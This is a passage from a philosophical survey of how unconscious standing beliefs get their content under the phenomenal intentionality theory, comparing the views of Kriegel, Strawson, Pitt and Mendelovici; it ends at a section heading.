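The interpreting thought has to be conscious to stop a regress. Someone who interprets the sleeper is itself in a state with content. If that state also got its content from interpretation, we would need a second interpreter to interpret the first, and so on. Daniel Dennett, who holds that all intentionality depends on interpretation, stops the regress differently. According to *Unconscious Content* (Vitasovic 2016), he divides the interpreter into simpler and simpler subsystems until only neurons remain, which are too simple to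 need interpreting. Kriegel stops the regress with conscious thoughts, which have content without being interpreted. He allows some of the interpreting to be unconscious, provided its content ultimately derives from a conscious interpretation.

Kriegel therefore needs thinking to have phenomenal intentionality of its own. The interpreter's thought that the sleeper's state is about monkeys can't be just a sensation or an image, so Loar and Pautz, who allow only sensory experiences, couldn't accept the account.

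Kriegel's account also depends on how rich the experience of thinking is. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici suggests that someone who thinks that the mental supervenes on the physical (roughly, that there can be no mental difference without a physical one) may have nothing in mind but the word, a picture of one thing above another and a vague sense of dependence. If the interpreter's thoughts contained this little, they couldn't give a philosopher's unconscious belief its full content. Kriegel can reply that his interpreter need only be possible, and that a possible being might have richer experiences of thinking than we do. But then the content of our beliefs would depend on experiences that perhaps no human has ever had.

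### What the interpreter knows

Kriegel describes his ideal interpreters as beings who "exercise the intentional stance perfectly under all conditions". The intentional stance is Dennett's term, which *Interpretivism* (Byrne) explains with Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer. Predicting the computer's moves from its physical make-up or its design is too complicated in practice. It is much easier to treat the machine as an opponent who wants to win and thinks it should get its queen out early. For Dennett, having a belief is nothing more than being ascribed it by the best interpretation of this kind. Kriegel adopts the method, but he insists that the ascriptions are literally true and that conscious states have their content without them.

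He also draws on Donald Davidson, who imagined a "radical interpreter" arriving in a completely unfamiliar land. The interpreter starts from basic facts, such as that a certain person uttered "es regnet" when it was raining, and works out both what the people mean and what they believe. To do this, the interpreter relies on a principle of charity, which is roughly to interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true. "Es regnet" could be a false remark about sunshine, but it is more charitable to take it as a true one about rain.

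Byrne insists that the interpreter can't start out knowing what the person believes, because then the theory would be trivial. Kriegel has to respect this rule for the derived contents he is trying to explain. But his interpreter can know everything else, including the state of the sleeper's brain, what the sleeper is disposed to do, all the experiences he has had or would have, and what those experiences represent. Knowing what the experiences represent doesn't make the theory trivial, because on Kriegel's view their content doesn't depend on interpretation. Dennett's interpreter can't have this information, since on Dennett's view all content depends on interpretation.

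Orlando says that Kriegel's interpreter follows a principle of charity too, and that all ascriptions of content rely on charity except a person's ascriptions of conscious experiences to herself. She ascribes a headache to herself simply by having it and noticing it, not by considering what would make best sense of her behaviour. Her ascriptions of content to her own unconscious states presumably also rely on charity.

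### The sleeper

Suppose the interpreter considers the sleeper. He is lying still, so his present behaviour is no help. But the interpreter knows that he once watched monkeys grab bananas at a zoo, and that the visit left traces in his brain. The interpreter also knows that if someone woke him and asked, he would consciously think, with conviction, that monkeys like bananas, and that if a monkey got into his kitchen, he would try to lure it out with a banana.

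One hypothesis is that he believes monkeys hate bananas. The interpreter can reject this hypothesis as quickly as Pautz would. Another is that he has no belief about the matter and merely remembers a sentence. That hypothesis would explain what he would say, but not what he would do in his kitchen.

A third hypothesis, that he believes monkeys like undetached banana parts, is harder to dismiss because it fits his behaviour just as well. Anyone who offers a monkey a banana also offers it undetached banana parts. Dennett's interpreter might have to leave the question open. Kriegel's interpreter knows that the man's waking thought would be about bananas, since its phenomenal character determines this, and that it would be perverse to give his unconscious belief a different content. So the interpreter consciously judges that the content of the man's state is that monkeys like bananas. Because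 the state is disposed to elicit this judgment, it already has that content, even if no such interpreter ever exists.

This account more easily handles cases that caused trouble for others. The man whose stroke destroyed everything he had learned about monkeys has the same past experiences as the sleeper, but an interpreter who examined his damaged brain would no longer ascribe the belief to him. Kriegel also doesn't require Peacocke's woman to have accepted a sentence saying that foreign degrees are worse, so the interpreter can conclude that she unconsciously believes it if that best explains her hiring decisions.

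The 2011 definition ascribes content to an "item", whereas Kriegel later wrote that the interpreter assigns a belief to the whole system. The later wording seems safer, because what the sleeper knows about monkeys may be spread over many traces in his brain, none of which is by itself about monkeys liking bananas.

### One account for beliefs, brains and words

The same procedure applies to states that are active but unconscious. To explain how a perceiver sees depth, the interpreter may need to treat certain cells as representing the offset between the two retinal images. If so, the cells represent that offset, even though the perceiver will never be conscious of it. Likewise, the word "fox" means what it does because an ideal interpreter of English speakers would ascribe that meaning to it. Kriegel uses one mechanism for beliefs, words and the cells, whereas Searle would need separate mechanisms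 for beliefs and words and would have none for the cells.

Kriegel's account may give content to too many things. Dennett's method works for chess computers, and Kriegel's definition doesn't require the thing being interpreted to have any experiences, so a machine without them might qualify. By the same method, we could even ascribe aims to Searle's water flowing downhill. Kriegel can exclude the water because an interpreter gains nothing by ascribing aims to it, since physics predicts what it does just as easily.

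But an interpreter who knew every physical fact would gain no predictive power by ascribing beliefs to people either. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) recounts a similar case from Dennett, who imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything humans do from physics alone. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss real patterns in human behaviour if they didn't also see us as having beliefs. If Kriegel adopts this answer, his interpreter will have to ascribe content to capture patterns, whether or not doing so helps with prediction. The account can then exclude the water only if there is no such pattern in how it flows, and it is hard to say how much of a pattern is enough.

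### Believers whom an interpreter would miss

Byrne argues against the thesis that someone has a belief if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute it to her. He objects that any interpreter would fail to interpret some believers correctly. One believer emits rays that confuse anyone who comes near. By a law of nature, her beliefs produce the rays, so we can't ask what the interpreter would say if the rays were absent. Another has extraordinarily sharp senses and believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching. If an interpreter began to watch, she would notice and stop believing it.

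These cases work only if the interpreter has to observe the believer. Byrne is willing to concede that Davidson's interpreter could work from a complete description instead. Kriegel's interpreter could do the same, and an unobserved sleeper is no harder to interpret from a description than an observed one.

Byrne has another objection that does apply to Davidson. Someone walking in a forest glimpses a rabbit in the grass, thinks "a rabbit", gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. She certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only what she actually did could not tell. The interpreter would also have to know what she would have done if, for instance, she had met a rabbit hunter just afterwards. Byrne replies that ordinary people and visiting anthropologists don't have such knowledge. He adds that if we let the interpreter know what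 the walker would have believed in other circumstances, we might as well say what she did believe.

The sleeper raises the same difficulty, since he does nothing all night. But Kriegel can answer it better than Dennett or Davidson. His interpreter is allowed to know which conscious thoughts the sleeper would have if he woke up, because his interpretivism isn't meant to explain the content of conscious thoughts. This also helps with Byrne's doubt that an interpreter could always learn a person's language, since an interpreter who knows what someone is consciously thinking when she speaks has an easier job than Davidson's interpreter.

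The drawback is that Kriegel's interpreter is much less like an ordinary person making sense of a neighbour. Byrne could find no clear argument for interpretivism in Dennett or Davidson, and supposed that any argument for it would start from everyday interpretation or anthropology. Kriegel needs a different argument, and he has one because he is looking for a way to derive unconscious content from conscious content.

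### When several interpretations fit

Pitt objects that Kriegel's definition makes it too easy for a state to have a content. It requires only that some possible interpreter, under some possible conditions, would ascribe the content. There are infinitely many possible interpreters and conditions, so a single unconscious state might have infinitely many contents, some of which contradict each other.

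Taken literally, the definition does seem to have this consequence. An ideal interpreter who had seen the sleeper only once, when he teased a monkey with a plastic banana, might reasonably judge that he thinks monkeys dislike bananas. But Kriegel can repair the definition by requiring the interpreter to have all the relevant evidence, and Orlando's summary of the book includes a requirement of ideal conditions. Ideal interpreters with the same complete evidence should usually agree.

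Two interpretations might still fit all the evidence equally well. Vitasovic thinks an ideal interpreter would then ascribe neither. She quotes Kriegel's answer that such cases should be "extremely infrequent, and to that extent harmless". She replies that even a little indeterminacy matters, because philosophers turn to phenomenal intentionality to explain why thoughts have determinate contents.

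Ties may not be so rare. Chalmers argues in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* that interpretivism, as a theory of all intentionality, leads to "rampant indeterminacies", but Kriegel isn't offering such a theory. In the sleeper's case, the conscious thought he would have on waking breaks the tie. But the cells in early vision don't give rise to a matching conscious thought, so it may well be unsettled whether they represent an offset between images, a distance, or something else.

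However, Vitasovic's objection seems too strict. Defenders of the theory need conscious thoughts to have determinate contents, and they need a source for determinate contents. It doesn't follow that everything with derived content has it determinately. Most words are somewhat vague, and a half-forgotten belief may be too. Byrne points out that an interpreter can give a definite verdict in such cases by ascribing an indeterminate belief.

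### Whether the interpreter does any work

Kriegel's account is circular if taking the intentional stance perfectly means ascribing the contents that states really have. It would then explain a state's content by appeal to an interpreter who counts as ideal only because their ascriptions match that content. So Kriegel has to describe the ideal interpreter in other terms. The interpreter might, for example, reason without error from complete evidence, follow the principle of charity and prefer the ascriptions that explain the most.

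But once we have listed these rules, it is unclear why we need an interpreter. We could say that the sleeper has the belief because the rules, applied to the facts about him, select it. This would be close to Lewis's theory, which also spoke of interpretation. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, counts Lewis as an interpretivist. Byrne does not, because he thinks a theory is interpretivist only if it cannot do without the interpreter, and Lewis was asking how the facts about a person determine what he believes, not how anyone could find out. *Mind Re-ascribed*, by Mölder, defends a version of interpretivism that explains mental states by ascription but rejects the ideal interpreter.

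Orlando makes a related point about Kriegel's discussion of Dennett's patterns. Kriegel says that the ideal interpreter must be responding to something in the state, since otherwise there would be no reason to interpret one state rather than another in a given way. He suggests that the interpreter may be detecting what the state tracks. Orlando answers that either causal relations or interpretation can determine the content, but not both, so if tracking determines it, the interpreter plays no part in doing so.

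This is more serious for Kriegel than for Dennett or Davidson, because consciousness enters his account of unconscious states through the interpreter. If we can remove the interpreter without changing any verdict, the sleeper's belief may not depend on anyone's conscious interpretation, although the sleeper's own experiences may still be part of the evidence.

Kriegel's best reply is probably that the rules and the interpreter play different roles. Facts about the sleeper's brain and behaviour, and the rules for interpreting them, determine which content an ideal interpreter would ascribe. They don't explain why there are any contents to ascribe, but the interpreter's conscious thought that monkeys like bananas does, because it has that content by itself. Orlando is then wrong to make Kriegel choose between tracking and interpretation, since tracking could be part of the evidence for an interpretation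 without being what content consists in. This reply is coherent, but Pautz could accept most of it and say that the sleeper's own experiences explain everything that Kriegel uses the interpreter's thought to explain.

### Whether a merely possible thought can give actual content

No ideal interpreter has ever existed, so nobody has had the conscious thought that is supposed to give the sleeper's belief its content. A natural reading of the moderate thesis requires actual experiences.

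Kriegel can point out that the disposition is actual even if the response to it isn't, just as Searle's bleach is still bleach in a closed bottle. The sleeper's brain is now in a state that would lead an ideal interpreter to ascribe the belief to him. Kriegel also can't rely on actual interpreters, since hardly anyone has thought about what the sleeper believes, and those who have might be mistaken.

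The reply explains how the sleeper can have the disposition, but it doesn't show that the disposition depends on consciousness in the way the theory requires. Imagine a world without experience that contains a creature that behaves just like the sleeper. An ideal interpreter from outside that world could presumably make sense of the creature by ascribing beliefs to it. The creature's states would then have derived content in a world with no phenomenal intentionality to derive it from. Yet Kriegel himself observes that if all intentionality derives from phenomenal intentionality, it seems to follow that there would be no intentionality without phenomenal intentionality.

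He could avoid this by adding a rule that the interpreter never ascribe beliefs to something that has no experiences. But without some independent reason for it, the rule would simply build the desired result into the definition. Alternatively, he could accept that content ultimately comes from possible rather than actual experience. The phenomenal intentionality theory would survive in a sense, but it would no longer imply that the sleeper's beliefs depend on anyone being conscious.

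### Content for the interpreter or for the sleeper

Mendelovici accepts that ascriptions create content, but she thinks they create it for the person who makes them. Suppose someone describing a robbery over dinner says, "Let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car." The salt shaker now stands for the car for her, but not necessarily for the other guests. By the same reasoning, if an ideal interpreter ascribes a belief about monkeys to the sleeper, his brain state is about monkeys for the interpreter, but it isn't obvious why it should be about monkeys for the sleeper.

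Some of Kriegel's own remarks support the objection. He distinguishes representing something from representing it to someone, and says that only conscious states represent something to someone by themselves. The rings of a tree can represent its age to a botanist, and an unconscious state in the visual system can represent a circle to a neuroscientist, because the botanist and the neuroscientist have their own representations of the rings and the state. The sleeper's belief seems to be another example, representing something to the interpreter as the rings do to the botanist.

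Kriegel might reply that a belief can represent something without representing it to anybody, at least while its owner is asleep. He can add that the ideal interpreter has to follow the evidence, and that any other ideal interpreter would reach the same judgment, whereas the dinner guest was stipulating and could have chosen the pepper mill instead. The comparison with humour also helps him, because if a joke is funny in virtue of the fact that it would amuse people under suitable conditions, it is funny even when told to someone who doesn't laugh.

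This shows that derived content need not be relative to the interpreter. But while a joke is funny only because of how people would respond to it, a belief is supposed to be part of how its owner takes the world to be. It remains odd for a stranger's possible thoughts to determine how someone takes the world to be, however well informed the stranger is. Byrne mentions theories in which the interpreter is the subject herself, perhaps with perfect powers of introspection. Such a version of Kriegel's account would answer Mendelovici's objection more directly, though the sleeper's ideal counterpart would be almost as remote from him as the stranger.

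Pitt objects to derived content in general on the ground that content is intrinsic to a state, and this objection would apply to either version. Against Kriegel, he compares being interpretable as thinking something with being interpretable as being in pain. An actor may be convincingly interpretable as being in pain and feel nothing.

The comparison works against an interpretivist theory of conscious thought. But Kriegel agrees with Pitt that conscious thoughts have their content intrinsically, and he claims only that the sleeper believes something about monkeys, not that the sleeper is thinking about them. It is much less clear that believing is like being in pain. Nobody can be in severe pain without feeling anything, but most people suppose that they still have beliefs while they sleep.

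Vitasovic adds that an ascription from outside makes no causal difference to the state. That is true, but Kriegel doesn't need it to make one, because the interpreter would ascribe the content on the basis of the state's causes and effects. Kriegel's view does share a problem with Searle's account of the school run. In both, what the state is about doesn't help make the person act.

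## Strawson and Pitt: standing beliefs have no content

Searle, Bourget, Pautz and Kriegel all assume that the sleeper's belief is about monkeys, and disagree about what makes it so. Galen Strawson and Pitt reject the assumption. They hold that while the man is in dreamless sleep, nothing in him is about monkeys. (Mendelovici agrees with them about intentionality, but thinks people give their beliefs content of another sort by ascribing it to themselves.)

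Brentano went further in 1874 and held that every mental state is conscious. Kriegel, who has written a largely sympathetic book about him, regards this as Brentano's one disastrous mistake. He thinks Brentano overlooked the best reason for believing in unconscious mental states, which is that they explain behaviour. A woman may be unpleasant to her father because of anger she isn't aware of. Much of what people do may make sense only if they have a standing desire to be happy. Someone may misjudge the length of a line because of arrowheads at its ends that are too faint to see consciously.

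Kriegel expects Brentano to reply that these cases involve only physiology. He thinks this reply depends on Brentano's dualism, the view that mind and body are different substances, and that we can drop the dualism, accept unconscious mental states and keep the rest of the system. Mendelovici (2020), in *Brentano on Phenomenal and Transitive Consciousness, Unconscious Consciousness, and Phenomenal Intentionality*, argues that we would also have to give up Brentano's view of intentionality. On that view, a mental state contains its object within itself, and a brain state doesn't do that just because something outside causes it. But Mendelovici doesn't think Brentano's mistake was that serious. The behaviour in these cases gives us reason to believe in brain states that carry information and affect what people do, and Brentano could accept those without calling them mental.

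This is a good reply about the arrowheads, but less obviously about the desire to be happy, because we explain what someone does by citing what she wants, and what the sleeper would do with a banana by citing what he believes.

### Strawson's sleeper

Strawson, in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, also uses the example of a sleeper. Louis is in dreamless sleep for thirty seconds. During that time he believes various things, without qualification, perhaps including that Mount Fuji is in Australia. The state of his neurons makes this true. Strawson imagines pointing a device with a two-way switch at Louis's brain. One setting would show all the experiences there, and there are none. The other would show everything else, in the terms of a perfected physics, and none of it is directed at Mount Fuji. If Louis were awake, the device would show his current experiences, but still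 not the thousands of beliefs he wasn't thinking about.

Strawson allows that people have beliefs while they sleep, but he thinks having a belief is being disposed to be in a state with content, not being in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him from a 2008 paper: "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state."

The device doesn't prove this. We wouldn't find what makes a banknote money by examining it under a microscope, because that depends on the note's relation to a bank and to the people who use it. A derivativist similarly thinks that the sleeper's brain state is about monkeys because of its relation to his experiences, so she wouldn't expect to find its content by looking at the neurons alone.

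Strawson also argues, in *Real Intentionality v.2*, that dispositions are the wrong kind of thing to have content. He says that a tendency to cause experiences of red is not itself red, in the ordinary sense of the word, and that a fragile glass doesn't contain any breaking. We can pick out a man's disposition to say yes when asked whether grass is green by mentioning the proposition that grass is green, but that doesn't mean the disposition has that content. We likewise call an empty jug a five-litre jug because of what it could hold.

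These comparisons show that a disposition to produce something needn't share its features, but not that it never can. Being red, breaking and holding water all require something to be present or happening in the object itself, and aboutness may not be like that. Strawson himself says that if he types a description of Mount Fuji, the page is about Mount Fuji because of what he was thinking when he typed it, while an identical page produced by accident would not be about anything. He calls what the typed page has "aboutness" and reserves "intentionality" for something that only experiences have. But if a page can get its aboutness from someone's thoughts, it is hard to see why a brain state couldn't.

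### Too many causes

Strawson has another argument that doesn't depend on these comparisons. Every effect carries some information about its cause. If that were enough for aboutness, the flight of a football would be about the kick, and nearly everything would be about something. Each thing would also be about too much, because it carries information about its cause, its cause's cause and so on.

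Conscious thoughts avoid this problem. Suppose Lucy is thinking about a moose called Mandy, whom she has seen. The causes of her thought include Mandy, the light that Mandy reflected and the activity in Lucy's optic nerves, but she is thinking only about Mandy. Strawson thinks this is because she takes her thought to be about a particular animal, and this taking is part of what her experience is like. Her experience settles which of the causes she is thinking about, though Mandy has to be among them.

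The sleeper's visit to the zoo left traces in his brain, and these have the same variety of causes. While he sleeps he isn't taking anything to be anything, so nothing in him now makes the traces about monkeys rather than light from monkeys. This seems right, but a derivativist can agree. She can say that the traces are about monkeys because he took the animals to be monkeys when he saw them, or because he would think of them as monkeys if he woke up.

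Strawson came close to saying this. In *Mental Reality*, according to Pitt, he allowed that some unconscious states of conscious creatures might have intentionality. In 2010 he suggested that they could have it only because of the conscious taking that helped to produce the person's dispositions. Pitt objects that a conscious state couldn't give content to an unconscious state by causing it, unless it gave that state an intrinsic property sufficient for content. But then content could exist without consciousness, and it would be unclear why only conscious states could confer it.

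Pitt assumes here, as in his objection to Smithies, that content has to be intrinsic. A better objection to the 2010 suggestion is that it covers too few beliefs. The sleeper has never thought about monkeys and gravel, so no past taking could give him the belief that monkeys don't like gravel.

### Pitt's photographs

Pitt argues against Smithies that a state with no phenomenal character can't have the content of a thought, and he applies this point to every unconscious state. He takes seriously only one way of avoiding this conclusion, which is that people might have experiences they aren't conscious of. He thinks there may be such experiences, but if he had to choose, he would say that unconscious states are contentless. He means the kind of content that a person can think or judge, and he concedes that unconscious brain states may carry information in some other sense.

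Pitt explains such states by comparing them to photographs on a computer's hard drive. The drive contains encodings that the right software and a screen can turn into pictures. It doesn't contain the pictures themselves, although we talk as if it did when we speak of copying and deleting photographs. The encodings aren't pictures, just as a recipe for a cake isn't a cake.

On this view, the sleeper has an encoding that would help produce the conscious thought that monkeys like bananas if someone woke him and asked what monkeys like. Until then, nothing in his head has that content. Strawson would say that the sleeper still believes that monkeys like bananas. Pitt might not put it that way, because he doesn't generally accept that a belief is a disposition to make a judgment, but the two agree about what is in the sleeper's head.

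The analogy explains well how a brain can store something without containing a copy of it, but it is less good at showing that what the brain stores has no content. A recipe isn't sweet, but it is still a recipe for a cake, and a file with no image in it can still be a wedding picture in the sense that matters to its owner. Pitt points out that with different software the same spots on the disk could produce music. But "gift" is also the German word for poison, and most people don't conclude that it means nothing in English. The sleeper's brain, moreover, already has its own way of turning encodings into thoughts. Pitt can resist this reply because he denies that words have meaning apart from our experience of them, but few derivativists will agree with him about that.

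### How a state without content could explain anything

If unconscious states have no content, it is puzzling that they work so well. People sometimes sleep on a problem and wake up with the answer. Pitt compares this to a program that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The program changes the encoding according to rules, and a coloured picture appears on the screen, though nothing inside the computer was ever coloured. Another program could take encodings of "if p then q" and "p" and produce an encoding of "q". We would recognise the result as logical, but Pitt says the computer hasn't inferred anything, because an inference is a transition between things that have content.

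Something must have set up the brain so that its processes give sensible results. Pitt thinks evolution did some of this, since creatures whose brains led them to act on bad logic fared worse, but that it couldn't have done all of it. Anything triangular is also trilateral (three-sided), so no interaction with the world could have given the brain a mechanism for detecting one of these properties and not the other. Yet we can think about a shape's angles without thinking about its sides. Pitt concludes that conscious thought, which can draw such distinctions, must have helped to train the unconscious brain, much as conscious practice trains a pianist.

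He also uses this to answer the objection that beliefs cause actions because of what they are about. He borrows Fred Dretske's idea of a structuring cause, which explains why one thing is set up to cause another. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools. The bending switches on the furnace, but the engineer connected the strip to the furnace because the strip's shape varies with the temperature.

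Pitt's example comes from logic, where "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false. A student who finds this strange has to keep reminding herself of the rule and applying it consciously. After enough practice, when she sees such a sentence, it immediately occurs to her that it is true. By then, a brain state that encodes the falsity of p and another that encodes the rule together produce a third, which gives rise to her conscious thought. Each state has its effects because of its physical properties. But the states are connected because of what she consciously thought while practising, so the content of those thoughts is part of the explanation.

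This gives a better account of the school run than Searle's or Kriegel's. Suppose that at breakfast the parent consciously thought about having to collect the daughter at three. Because of what it was about, the thought left a brain state that makes the parent get up from the desk at half past two. Unlike the thoughts that Searle and Kriegel appeal to, this one has occurred, so it can help cause the parent's action.

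But the account has two gaps. First, Pitt admits that he has no explanation of how a conscious thought's content can affect the brain. He thinks we know that it does, which is fair, but the most important step is left unexplained. Second, some standing beliefs seem not to come from conscious thoughts with the same content. Peacocke's woman may never have thought that foreign degrees are worse, even though her hiring decisions suggest that she believes it. Pitt could say that many small experiences, such as faint disappointment at certain applications, shaped her brain. Those experiences would explain her decisions without any thought about the worth of foreign degrees.

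### Action, memory and criticism

Most everyday explanations still work on this view. Suppose a monkey gets into the kitchen and the man reaches for a banana without thinking about it. We can still say that he did so because he believes that monkeys like bananas. The words "monkeys like bananas" pick out his disposition by the thought it would produce, just as "five-litre" picks out the empty jug by what it would hold. The explanation is true and useful in the same way as saying that the jug didn't overflow because it was a five-litre jug.

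Strawson considers the objection that standing beliefs must have content because they explain what we do when we act without conscious thought. He replies that if they had content, so would the states of robots and pocket calculators that have no experience. This is a problem for someone who thinks a state's role in producing behaviour is enough to give it content, but less of one for a derivativist, who can say that a calculator has no experiences for its states to derive content from.

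Stored knowledge doesn't seem to require content either. The sleeper differs from the man whose stroke destroyed everything he had learned about monkeys, because only the sleeper still has the encoding. Strawson imagines a man with a hard disk under his ribs that gives him access to a database. If we ask him for the atomic number of mercury, it comes to mind as easily as the atomic number of gold, which he learned years ago. The disk surely had no mental content before anyone plugged it in. If surgeons plug it in while he is asleep, people who think dispositions have content will apparently have to say that the disk acquires mental content at that moment, though he feels nothing. Strawson thinks this should worry them. It is odd, but a piece of metal can likewise become the key to a house, without changing, when someone fits a new lock.

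Rational criticism is harder to account for. If the sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas and also that they dislike all fruit, he is inconsistent now, not only when he next thinks about monkeys. Smithies uses cases like this to argue that beliefs have content. Strawson and Pitt can reply that we often criticise people for their dispositions. Someone who brakes too late is a bad driver even when she is asleep, because of how she would drive. Similarly, we can criticise the sleeper because his thoughts would contradict each other.

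This explains why the criticism is fair, but it changes what we are criticising. It seems natural to say that the sleeper is wrong about something, but on this view he is only liable to be wrong. Whether that matters depends on how seriously we take the natural description, and Strawson doesn't take it very seriously. He suspects that people who imagine beliefs with content inside a sleeper are picturing little sentences stored in the sleeper's head rather than dispositions.

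### Whether thinking already requires belief

Schiller thinks eliminativism is untenable for anyone who explains intentionality by experience, though he argues for this only briefly. He starts from Searle's claim that the aspects under which a conscious thought presents things must matter to the thinker. Schiller takes this to mean she must be able to tell the thought apart from others. If she is thinking that a ball is red, we naturally conclude that she believes her thought represents the ball and represents redness. So the eliminativist needs beliefs to explain how people pick out the conscious thoughts that are supposed to be the source of all content.

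Pitt can reply with his view that being aware of a conscious thought is simply having it, without forming a further representation of it. If so, the thinker can distinguish a thought about a red ball from one about a blue ball because the two thoughts are different experiences, whether or not she has any beliefs about them. Strawson agrees that people have beliefs, so he can instead accept that she believes something about her thought, and say that this belief is only a disposition to have further thoughts about it.

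Schiller says only that beliefs help to explain how a thinker tells her thoughts apart, which seems compatible with both derivativism and the view that standing beliefs have no content. A stronger version of his argument might even cause more trouble for derivativists than for Strawson and Pitt. Derivativists say that beliefs get their content from conscious thoughts, so their explanation would be circular if a conscious thought could not have its content unless the thinker already had a belief about it.

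### How much of the dispute is verbal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that eliminativists and derivativists are partly disagreeing about words. We can test this by describing the sleeper without using "content" or "intentional" for anything unconscious. Searle and Strawson would then say almost the same thing. Both think that the sleeper's brain can cause a conscious thought about monkeys, and that his belief is nothing more than neurophysiology while he sleeps. Strawson thinks that he and Searle may differ only in emphasis, and says that he is mostly offering a way of putting things.

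In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson had already argued that only beings capable of experience have mental properties, but that which of their nonexperiential properties we call mental may be merely a matter of convenience. So the distinction he cares about is between beings that can have experiences and beings that can't, and most derivativists would draw it in the same place.

Pitt and Bourget have a more fundamental disagreement about whether a conscious thought has its content intrinsically or by being related to something outside the mind. They would still disagree even if everyone agreed on how to describe the sleeper.

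The encyclopedia's suggestion also fits Searle and Bourget better than Kriegel and Pautz, who don't identify a standing belief with a disposition to have a conscious thought. Eliminativism seems at first to have an advantage. Unlike derivativists, Strawson doesn't have to explain how Schwitzgebel's cluster of dispositions comes to be about anything, so he can adopt Schwitzgebel's account, which easily handles the case of Tom's forgotten keys.

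But Strawson also says that people believe particular things, so he needs to say what makes it true that someone believes one thing and not another. This is easy for the sleeper, because the thought he would have on waking is about bananas. But Tom would deny that his keys are in his pocket, and Peacocke's woman would sincerely reject the belief we want to ascribe to her, so Strawson can't appeal to such a thought in their cases. He could appeal to what would make best sense of their behaviour, as Pautz and Kriegel do, but then he would have to say whether making sense of people in this way depends on their experiences. Derivativists were trying to answer that question when they asked where the content of a belief comes from.

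## Mendelovici: beliefs as contents we ascribe to ourselves

Like Strawson, Mendelovici denies that standing beliefs are intentional, but she thinks believers give them content of a different kind. On her view, the sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas because he is disposed to accept that thought as his own. She calls beliefs "self-verifying fictions" because people come to have them by making them up.

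### Content without intentionality

Mendelovici's book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) identifies original intentionality with experience and, as Stratman reports, denies that there is any derived intentionality. But she allows that some states represent things without being intentional, and that these states derive from intentional ones. She calls this derived representation. Allowing it makes her a much milder eliminativist than Strawson. She thinks the sleeper does represent that monkeys like bananas, in something like the way a word or a road sign represents something.

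Mendelovici, in *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, gives two reasons for distinguishing this from derived intentionality, though the two may look the same. A stop sign means "stop" for drivers and not for cats, whereas a conscious thought doesn't need anyone to assign it a content. What a sign represents can also be indeterminate, but she thinks what is immediately in consciousness never is.

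A derivativist could accept both differences and still call both kinds of state intentional. In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, Woodward suspects that Mendelovici and Searle differ here only in notation, since both distinguish conscious from derived content and think the distinction is important. According to Stratman, Mendelovici even recommends self-ascription as the best fallback for anyone who wants to accept derived intentionality. How beliefs get their content remains in dispute.

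*Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, a later paper Mendelovici wrote for a collection that Schwitzgebel co-edited, defines a belief as a cognitive state that represents a proposition and involves something like accepting it. Under this definition, a belief must represent something but need not be intentional, so she can say that the sleeper has a belief without contradicting the book. The paper is more cautious than the book because it takes no side on whether derived representation is a kind of intentionality, but its account of the sleeper is essentially the same.

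### The condition for self-ascription

Woodward quotes the book's condition for standing states. A person derivatively represents a content, C+, if she takes herself to be in a state that has it. She takes herself to be in such a state if:

1. she is disposed, after sufficient reflection, to accept that she has a state with a certain content, C; and
2. C is the same as C+, or she takes C to mean C+.

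The representation is always "for" the person who does the ascribing. The later paper sometimes gives a simpler version of the first part, on which a content belongs to someone if she is disposed to accept it as her own when she entertains it. This version seems slightly less demanding, since she might accept a content as her own without thinking about her own states.

Mendelovici supports the condition with an argument about signs and words. A stop sign means "stop" because we accept that it does, and "dog" means what it does for the same reason. If someone ascribes a content to a thing, the thing has that content for her. People also ascribe contents to their own thoughts and to themselves, so they and their thoughts have those contents. A stop sign on an empty road at night still means "stop" even if nobody is thinking about it, and a man in dreamless sleep can still be ascribing a belief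 to himself.

The argument gives a good reason to think that ascription is enough for derived representation. But Mendelovici also holds that nothing else is enough, and she needs this claim to rule out the accounts of Searle, Bourget and Pautz. The example of stop signs doesn't establish it, because a sign is connected with experience only through the people who use it. The sleeper's belief is connected with his own experiences in many ways, and one of these might give it content without any ascription.

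Mendelovici suggests that tacitly accepting something may just be a disposition to accept it. That would also weaken the comparison with signs, because somebody once decided what stop signs would mean, but the sleeper has never considered whether monkeys like gravel. The sleeper's belief about gravel would then get its content from a thought he may never have, as it does on Searle's account.

### Cashing out

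Mendelovici first developed the idea of self-ascription for conscious thoughts, which she thinks have much less content than we suppose. In *Immediate and Reflective Senses* (2019), she adapts an example about numbers from Bourget. It is obvious that 70 times 100 is 7,000, but the same equation is far from obvious in binary. If we had the numbers themselves in mind, the notation would make no difference. So we probably have in mind something like the numerals, perhaps with a rough sense of size.

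Similarly, a philosopher may think that the mental supervenes on the physical with little in mind but the word "supervenes" and a vague sense of dependence. If she asked herself what she meant, she could answer that by "X supervenes on Y" she means that there can be no difference in X without a difference in Y. Mendelovici calls this answer a cashing-out thought because it specifies that one content unpacks into another.

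The philosopher might go on to explain what she means by "difference" or "can". If she continued until she had nothing to add, she would reach the fully cashed-out content, which is her best understanding of supervenience. Because she is disposed to do this, her thin conscious content already stands for the full one, and so derivatively represents it, even if she never gives the explanation. She can reason with the thin content, as people do arithmetic with numerals, and retrieve the rest when she needs it.

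A cashing-out thought must have content too, and if it got all its content from a further ascription, there would be a regress. Mendelovici answers that the thought gets the content it needs from its own phenomenal character. People can therefore ascribe only what they could in principle experience, perhaps bit by bit, or what they could pick out through such an experience.

Pautz, who reviewed the book, thinks this relies heavily on a few basic contents. Besides what the senses present, the book mentions contents such as approximate number, identity, causation, goodness and a few schematic notions, and people have to build everything else from these. Pautz also asks about a brain that exists for only twenty seconds. Most people who accept the phenomenal intentionality theory will agree that it could have a single experience of colour and no others. If a complex mathematical content is also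 a possible experience, it seems that the brain could have only that experience, but it is hard to see how it could have the concept of a number without ever having experienced a number of things. Mendelovici could reply that some experiences are possible only in a mind that has had others, but she would then need to explain why.

### Direct and indirect ascription

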